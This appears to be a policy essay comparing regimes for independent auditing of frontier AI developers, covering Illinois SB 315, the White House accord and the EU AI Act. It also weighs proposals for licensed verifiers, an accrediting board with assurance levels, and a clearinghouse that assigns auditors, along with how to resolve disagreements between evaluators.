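Illinois went further than California on audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, and covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a developer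 just above the threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of revenue, so bad publicity may matter more.

Under SB 315, a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. This resembles certification to ISO/IEC 42001, except that each developer writes many of the promises it has to keep. If the framework promised a refusal test but no minimum score, a developer that ran the test and got 60% could pass the audit. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) could therefore mislead the hospital by describing these as audits of AI models, as could Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which calls them safety audits.

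According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the law lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, access that evaluators elsewhere have had to negotiate for. In its report, the auditor must explain its methods, the information it reviewed and its conflicts of interest. State officials can see the report, but the public gets only a high-level summary published by the developer.

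Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it isn't clear what these are for AI. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but it is hard to name a generally accepted standard for auditing a catastrophic-risk framework. By the committee's account, SB 315 also has no equivalent of California's designation of auditors. Illinois will therefore require audits without approving anyone to do them, while few companies will have to hire the auditors California approves. The simplest fix would be for Illinois to accept California's IVOs, although it would then depend on another state's choice of auditors.

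### The White House accord

Federal policy has moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It also reports that Trump promised to name someone to oversee the accord.

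The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A company that hired a friendly auditor, or gave a strict one too little access, would face criticism but no penalty under the accord. But the companies have publicly committed to the principle of outside auditing, which may make it harder for them to oppose a binding rule later.

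### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or identifies people by their faces. These systems must meet rules on risk management, data, accuracy, cybersecurity and other matters, and someone must check that they comply before they go on sale. A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, though authorities can rebut the presumption. A provider may choose not to follow the standards, but must then show by other means that its system complies.

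In most of the uses the EU AI Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. They review their own documents, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the system. If a hospital buys software to prioritise emergency patients, the supplier's own assessment might be the only one under the Act. AI built into a product such as a lift or medical device normally goes through that product's existing approval procedure, which often involves a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has approved and reported to the European Commission.

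Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may choose between assessing itself and using a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the provider hasn't followed them in full, it generally needs the notified body. Finishing the standards will therefore let some companies do without an outside certifier. This makes the dispute over who sits on JTC 21 more important, because a vague standard could free a company from both strict requirements and independent checking.

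A provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, but the Act makes certification shopping harder than California does. The provider must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, and the bodies must tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw an approval. These rules cover only formal applications, so a provider could still approach several bodies informally before applying. Notified bodies must also be independent of the provider's competitors, which AEF-1 doesn't clearly require of evaluators.

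A notified body can examine the provider's test data and can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests. It can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. For listed uses, the certificate lasts up to four years, and a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

In Europe, national authorities can demand a system's documentation and data after it goes on sale. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request a technical test if the documents aren't enough to determine whether the system violates the law. Officials can therefore test a provider's claims without its permission, but universities have no such right.

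An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The standards are also incomplete. EN 18286 covers only quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements for accuracy or security, which need separate standards.

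### General-purpose models in the European Union

The model in the hospital's refusal test would fall under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. The duties in that part began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. No notified body certifies these models. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

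Harmonised standards could eventually define what this involves. For now, developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers should bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. A developer can go without the independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started.

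The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. These powers come closer than anything in California or Illinois law to a legal power to check a developer's 98% figure, but only the AI Office holds them, and a rival laboratory can't invoke them.

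The table compares the arrangements as they stood in late November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who writes the method | Who tests or audits | Who approves the tester | Who pays | Who may repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Each IVO proposes its own | An IVO, if the developer wants one | Government Operations Agency | Developer, at market rates | Nobody has a right to |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditor, using industry standards where they exist | Registered auditor | Nobody; the state only registers auditors | Usually the audited company | Nobody has a right to; auditors keep records for ten years |
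| Illinois, SB 315 | Auditor, using accepted auditing practice | Independent auditor the developer retains | No state approval | Developer | Nobody has a right to; officials can see the report |
| White House accord | No binding rule | External auditor | No binding rule | Presumably the company | Nobody has a right to |
| EU, self-assessed high-risk systems | Standards committees or the provider | Provider | Nobody | Provider | National authorities, in some cases |
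| EU, systems needing a notified body | Standards committees or the provider | Provider, then the notified body | National authority | Provider | Notified body; national authorities in some cases |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer, guided by the code of practice | Developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators | No formal approval | Developer | AI Office or experts it appoints |

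## Proposed designs for overseeing AI evaluators

Most of these laws let the developer choose and pay its own auditor, and the American ones don't specify who decides when two competent auditors disagree about a model. Three proposals are meant to improve on these laws. One would have governments license private verifiers and let them compete for clients. Another would create a board to inspect AI auditors' work, and a third would set up a clearinghouse to assign auditors to companies.

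### A market of licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a market of this kind for AI in 2023 and have since updated their proposal. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures can't turn general legal duties into technical requirements quickly enough, and that leaving those requirements to industry lets private companies make choices about values that the public should make through its representatives. Under the proposal, a government would decide what results it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Regulators would win customers by finding better or cheaper methods, and would lose their licences if they failed to deliver the results.

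The non-profit Fathom promotes a milder version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed verifiers (IVOs) compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in to earn a trusted label and "legal clarity". California's SB 813 kept the name IVO and state approval, but dropped most of the legal reward. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would create licensed IVOs nationwide.

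The market guards against capture mainly by dividing roles among different organisations. The government sets the outcomes but doesn't run the tests, developers don't certify themselves, and a captured verifier can lose its licence while others keep operating.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks this protection would fail because verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price. He compares them to the credit rating agencies, which also had government recognition and clients who could go elsewhere. He doubts the threat of punishment would help. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, and governments avoid closing large accounting firms because so few would remain. He also thinks some buyers might prefer a lenient verifier, since they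 wouldn't bear all the harm an AI system could do.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, had argued that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl replied that good evidence of vaccines' safety hasn't kept vaccines out of politics. This shows that people will fight over facts whoever establishes them, but it may still be useful for someone other than a politician to do the measuring.

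A bigger weakness in Freedman's argument is that testers can't separate facts from choices so neatly. If the government says only that a model must not materially help people make pathogens, the verifier has to decide whether half a recipe counts as material help. Hadfield and Clark's worry about private companies making public choices would then apply to the verifiers. Freedman's argument also concerns pressure from politicians, whereas Scholl is mainly worried about pressure from clients.

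Fathom comes closer to answering Scholl in its *Congressional Briefing*, which says that a well-designed marketplace would reward rigour and better methods. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* even promises that the safest systems will "rise to the top". That requires buyers to recognise rigorous work, and the practitioners in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* say that at present they can't. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate" and that it is hard to compare numbers across firms if everyone invents their own test.

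Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN makes a similar point in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), asking for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both men sell assurance, so they stand to gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals. But they know the market well, and their description of it fits Scholl's prediction better than Fathom's.

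Fathom accepts that the market needs more than licences. It calls for independence rules, accreditation, clearer liability and minimum technical criteria, and cites with approval a framework that includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Scholl objects to the most obvious safeguard, assigning verifiers at random. He says that if verifiers can't win clients, they lose the incentive to improve, which was the reason for having a market.

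That is true of a simple lottery, but an assigner could also reward good work. If repeat tests showed that one verifier misses 5% of serious faults and another misses 20%, the assigner could give the better one twice as many tickets in the draw. More accurate verifiers would then get more business, and developers still couldn't choose their verifier. But an authority would have to run the repeat tests and the draw, so verifiers would be competing to satisfy that authority instead of their clients. This may well be an improvement, but it isn't much like the market Fathom describes.

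### An accrediting board and its four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies.

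The AI board would write standards for auditors, subject to final government approval. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and could revoke accreditation and impose fines. One suggested way to inspect an audit is to have a separate auditor repeat it with the same access. This would check whether the audit is reproducible, which none of the American laws requires.

Auditors would also have to say how sure they were. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), with very rough cost estimates.

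| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; several versions of one system, without its internals, and a little non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
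| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the system's internals, company records and interviews with staff | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs the company didn't disclose | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
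| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the two lower levels, only the AAL-2 auditor checks that the model it tested is the one on sale, which is an important difference for the hospital. It also reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, so it might discover that the developer had published the best of five results. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the developer says on trust.

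An audit's level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which may be that the company is unsafe. Buyers could easily and wrongly assume that a company with an AAL-3 audit must be safer than one with an AAL-1 audit.

Brundage and his co-authors recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. Apollo's four-month assessment of OpenAI is about as long as an AAL-2 audit. But an AAL-2 auditor interviews staff across several departments to learn how the company really makes decisions, and that is harder to learn when the company approves the interviewees in advance.

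The proposal has separate safeguards for each group that might capture the board. To limit any one government's influence, several governments would appoint and remove board members, its funding would come from varied sources, and standards could differ between countries. To limit the influence of developers and auditors, the board would have "significant representation" from outside both industries. Lead auditors couldn't hold shares directly in a company they audited, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms in either direction.

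The United States probably could not give foreign governments this role in a board that can fine American firms. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made PCAOB members hard to remove, because it left the president with too little control over them. The PCAOB has also faced domestic political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, removed the board's chair in 2021 after a change of president, and the next chair resigned at the Commission's request after another change in 2025.

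The PCAOB's staff were vulnerable too. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG, or hoped to, gave it confidential lists of which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered some of the paperwork for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. Independent board members would not have prevented this, because the leaks came from staff below them. A board overseeing AI evaluators could reduce this risk by choosing audits at the last moment and making its inspectors wait before joining a firm they had inspected. But *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI safety full-time, so many of the board's inspectors would have to come from the organisations they inspect.

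A more immediate problem is who pays the auditor. The proposal requires payment from someone other than the developer only at AAL-3, which isn't available yet. For lower levels, it proposes standard contract terms to discourage auditor shopping and calls for urgent research into alternatives. The appendix highlights payment by insurers or regulators. An insurer that must pay for an accident has a good reason to want an accurate audit. It has less reason to care about harm its policy excludes, or about catastrophes far larger than it could pay for. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which also helps fund AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These ties are a reason to get an outside opinion on using insurers, though they don't make insurers a bad choice.

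### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between them. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and use the money to support auditors, including new firms. It would also assign auditors to audits. As in Gujarat, auditors would then have much less to gain from pleasing the companies they audit.

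A July 2025 proposal in Tech Policy Press would create an industry fund to pay for assessments of AI companies. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them between companies, and give them a protected way to report interference. But the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers support, would convene the founding members and provide the initial money, so developers could influence the rules from the start.

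The clearinghouse avoids that problem by relying on the government, but the Federation of American Scientists, which proposed it, also sees risks in this. It says that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have put new limits on the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that partisan influence on them has grown. It concludes that agencies should oversee private auditors instead of doing all the technical work themselves. That would keep politicians away from the tests, but "direct government oversight" would still let them influence who runs the tests.

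A captured clearinghouse could do more damage than a captured auditor, because it would control the list of auditors, their pay and their assignments. Suppose it has accredited ten auditors, of whom three are lenient. A fair draw sends a developer to a lenient auditor 30% of the time. If an official can secretly reject a strict auditor and redraw from all ten up to twice, the chance rises to about 66%. If the clearinghouse finds excuses to drop four of the seven strict auditors, three of the remaining six are lenient, and even a fair draw sends the developer to a lenient one half the time.

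Secret redraws are fairly easy to prevent. The clearinghouse could publish its list of auditors and the code for the draw in advance, then use a public lottery number to make the selection, so that outsiders could check each assignment. The clearinghouse would still control who is on the list, so a different body should accredit the auditors, or at least hear appeals from those the clearinghouse rejects. Laboratories that don't depend on the clearinghouse for money should run the repeat tests.

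The opt-in fee is harder to defend because if a developer can stop paying after a harsh audit, the clearinghouse has the same reason to keep developers happy that auditors have now. The clearinghouse could ask for multi-year commitments, but a compulsory fee would work better because a developer couldn't stop paying if it disliked its auditor.

### What an honest audit can leave out

All three proposals concentrate on who should check AI companies, but an honest and independent auditor can still be asked to check the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that third-party assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm and the harms that affect people most. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that substantially help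 or replace human judgement, so an employer may decide that its tool is exempt because a manager makes the final choice. The audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool could pass while rejecting most disabled applicants.

An AI model could pass every test for catastrophic risk and still give a hospital's Spanish-speaking patients worse advice than its other patients. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make the makers and users of algorithms accountable, and that the institutions around those audits needed careful design. In a market of verifiers, an elected government could include everyday harms among the outcomes it sets. The accrediting board could reserve some of its outside seats for people affected by AI, and the clearinghouse could let patients' groups or unions ask for an audit. Each change would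 require someone to pay for audits that developers don't want.

### Two accredited evaluators disagree

Suppose a rule requires developers to add safeguards before releasing any model that can complete at least 50% of a set of tasks in planning biological experiments. Two accredited evaluators test the same model, and the first gets 44% while the second gets 56%. Both followed the standard, but the second let the model use a search tool.

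A gap of 12 points doesn't prove that either evaluator was careless or dishonest, because two honest laboratories could differ by as much as 14 points in the earlier example of laboratory effects. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that the sources of variation multiply as evaluators move from testing a model alone to testing a whole system. The three designs would handle the disagreement differently.

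| Design | Who learns of it | Who can repeat the test | Who decides | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market of verifiers | Perhaps only the developer | Any verifier the developer hires | In effect the developer, by choosing which result to use | The developer, by trying another verifier |
| Accrediting board | The board, if it inspects the audits | Another auditor with the same access | Each auditor for its own report; the board judges only the audits | The developer, through arbitration |
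| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, if both auditors report to it | Another auditor that it assigns | Nobody, unless the law gives someone the power to rule on the model | Whoever the law allows; ideally to a separate body |

In the market, the developer would show the government the 44% result and withhold the 56% one, unless licence conditions or the law required verifiers to report every result. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would have more power here than Fathom's verifiers because, as Scholl notes, they could impose meaningful penalties without dropping the client. The regulator that got 56% could insist on safeguards, but the developer might then move to the other regulator.

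The accrediting board would be better at finding the cause. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors record their methods, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to check them, so an inspector should notice the search tool. But the board might reasonably decide that both audits were competent. The PCAOB inspects auditors' work and doesn't issue its own opinion on a company's accounts, so a board based on it could approve both audits without deciding whether the model was too dangerous to release. It could write a rule about search tools for future audits. The proposed arbitration covers disputes between a developer and its auditor, so it wouldn't help a member of the public who believed the 56%.

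The clearinghouse could send in a third evaluator. If that evaluator got 51%, the average would be just over 50%, but with the earlier example's figures the margin of error would be almost 6 points either way. More tests would narrow the margin, but the developer would be waiting to release its model, and the evaluators would still have to agree on whether to allow the search tool.

Somebody has to decide in advance what to do when the evidence about a model's safety is unclear. A cautious rule would treat the model as dangerous until the evidence showed it was clearly below the threshold. This would delay the release of some safe models, while the opposite rule would allow the release of some dangerous ones. Evaluators can estimate how often each mistake would happen, but an elected government or a regulator answerable to one should decide which mistake is worse.

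An appeals process could favor developers, who will have lawyers and a strong reason to appeal, over the people a dangerous model could harm, who may not know that two evaluators disagreed. One remedy would be to publish both results and give anyone who can document a discrepancy the right to request another test. The authority would need to reject frivolous requests, but it should have to publish its reasons.

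### What can be open and what needs one authority

| Design | Would work with openly licensed methods | Needs an exclusive authority |
|---|---|---|
| Market of verifiers | Minimum tests, harnesses, scoring rules and report formats | Setting the required outcomes; granting and revoking licences |
| Accrediting board | Auditing standards, definitions of the assurance levels and procedures for repeating an audit | Revoking accreditation; ordering access for a repeat audit; controlling who may use the AAL labels |
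| Clearinghouse | Accreditation criteria, the code for the draw and the tests themselves | Running the draw; collecting compulsory fees |

A verifier that has to publish every improvement to its methods under an open licence may not bother to make any, because rivals could copy them. But if each verifier keeps its methods private, the hospital can't compare their scores. Fathom's idea that technical criteria should be "floors, not ceilings" suggests a compromise, in which every verifier runs the same openly licensed tests and may add private ones. The government could pay for improvements to the common tests, since no single verifier would profit much from them.

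Like the foundation behind Kubernetes, the accrediting board could let anyone copy and revise its standards as long as the board controlled the labels. Without that control, a careless auditor could write an easier version of AAL-2 and sell it under the same name.

The case for a monopoly is strongest for assigning auditors, because a developer that could choose between two clearinghouses would pick the one more likely to send a lenient auditor. The final ruling on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold also needs to come from a single authority in each country, or a developer could follow whichever ruling it preferred. Neither power requires secret methods, though the authority would have to keep the hazardous biology questions sealed. It could still publish its rules for drawing auditors, both evaluators' scores and the reasons for its ruling.
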